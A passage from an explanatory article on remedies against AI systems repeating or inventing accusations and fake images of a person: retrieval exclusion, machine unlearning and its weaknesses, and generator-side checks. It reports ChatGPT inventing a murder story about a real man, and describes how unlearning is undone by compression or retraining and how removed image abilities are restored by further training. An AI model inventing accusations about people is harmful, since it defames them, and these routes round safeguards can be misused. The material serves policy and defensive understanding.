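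The company could instead block only answers that combine the name with the accusation. That would spare her namesakes most of the harm, but the software would have to recognise "took cash from a client", "accepted a bribe" and every other wording of the accusation. It would also have to allow an answer explaining that the video is fake.

### Excluding a page from retrieval

A company can leave the name alone and stop its system from using the page:

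1. Irene reports the address, or a regulator or search engine passes it on.
2. The company removes the page from the collection that its AI system searches, or bars the system from using it in answers about her.
3. It deletes stored copies of the page and any saved answers based on it.
4. It checks for the same text or picture at new addresses.

The second step could also close the gap delisting leaves. An engine could check its delisting records against the draft answer as well as the question. If the draft names Irene and relies on a page Google has delisted for her name, the engine would discard that page and try again. People researching bribery in general could still get an answer based on the page, but without her name.

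Exclusion does not stop accusations that the model learned or made up, and it could lead to more invented ones. If the system finds too little about a person, the model may invent details unless the developer has trained it to say that it doesn't know. Better retrieval helped in Holmen's case. ChatGPT stopped giving the murder story after OpenAI let it search the web for questions about people, although the company had not shown that the model's weights had changed.

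### Removing information from a model's weights

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable way is to train a new model without the data, which is far too expensive to do for each complaint. Developers can instead adjust the existing weights, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = −F(θ) + λ × K(θ)

F is the model's average error on the text it should forget, and K is its average error on the ordinary text it should keep. Because of the minus sign, the method favors errors on the text it should forget. λ sets how strongly the method protects the ordinary text.

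Unlearning methods that protect the model's other knowledge make only small changes to its weights, and small changes are easy to undo. Many people run models in a compressed form, with each weight rounded to save memory. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the compressed model keeps one decimal place, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models that had gone through this kind of unlearning still held an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

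In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on other, unrelated facts from the set, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

Both methods require access to the weights, which anyone can get for an openly published model. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A recruiter using a commercial chatbot will not retrain it, so for Irene it may be enough that the accusation stops appearing in ordinary answers. But unlearning would not have helped Holmen much, because the model had no record of a murder to remove.

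| Remedy | Accusation on a retrieved page | Accusation learned in training | Accusation that no page contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Helps with name searches on that engine | No effect | No effect |
| De-indexing | Stops it on that engine | No effect on existing models | No effect |
| Exclusion from retrieval | Stops it in that AI system | No effect | No effect, or slightly worse |
| Name filter | Stops it, along with other answers using the name | Same | Same |
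| Unlearning | No effect | Reduces it, though people may recover it | Little effect |

### New fakes on demand

Someone who can't find the fake image of Irene can make another from her portrait with an AI system, and the new image will have a different hash and perhaps no web address.

This raises displacement (d) in the earlier formula for views. If a further quarter of the viewers lost through suppression make their own fakes, the remaining 640 views a month rise to 760, counting the new pictures as views. For the recruiter, d is still zero, so easy generation makes delisting less effective mainly against people who want a fake.

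Only controls on the tools can stop a picture before it exists, as the Grok episode made plain. A company that runs an image generator can check at several points:

- It can refuse requests to undress a person in an uploaded photograph, whatever words the user chooses.
- It can examine the finished picture before showing it, and discard sexual images of people who appear to be real.
- It can require proof of consent before anyone makes a realistic image or video of a named person, which would also cover the faked bribe.
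- It can suspend accounts that keep trying, and keep records for the police.

Closing the accounts of people who keep making abusive attempts can greatly reduce their chance of getting a picture. Suppose the check on requests misses 10% of abusive attempts, and the check on finished pictures independently misses 10% of those that get through. Then 1% of attempts succeed, and somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a picture (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 3%. In practice the two checks will often miss the same attempts, and a determined person can open another account.

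A developer can also remove sexual images from the training data, so that the model is bad at producing them. This helps with models that people download and run on their own computers, where no company can check requests. But users can restore the ability by training the model further on pornography. Invisible marks in generated pictures don't prevent fakes, but they could help Irene prove that the video of her taking cash came from a generator, if the forger used a tool that adds them and did not strip them out.
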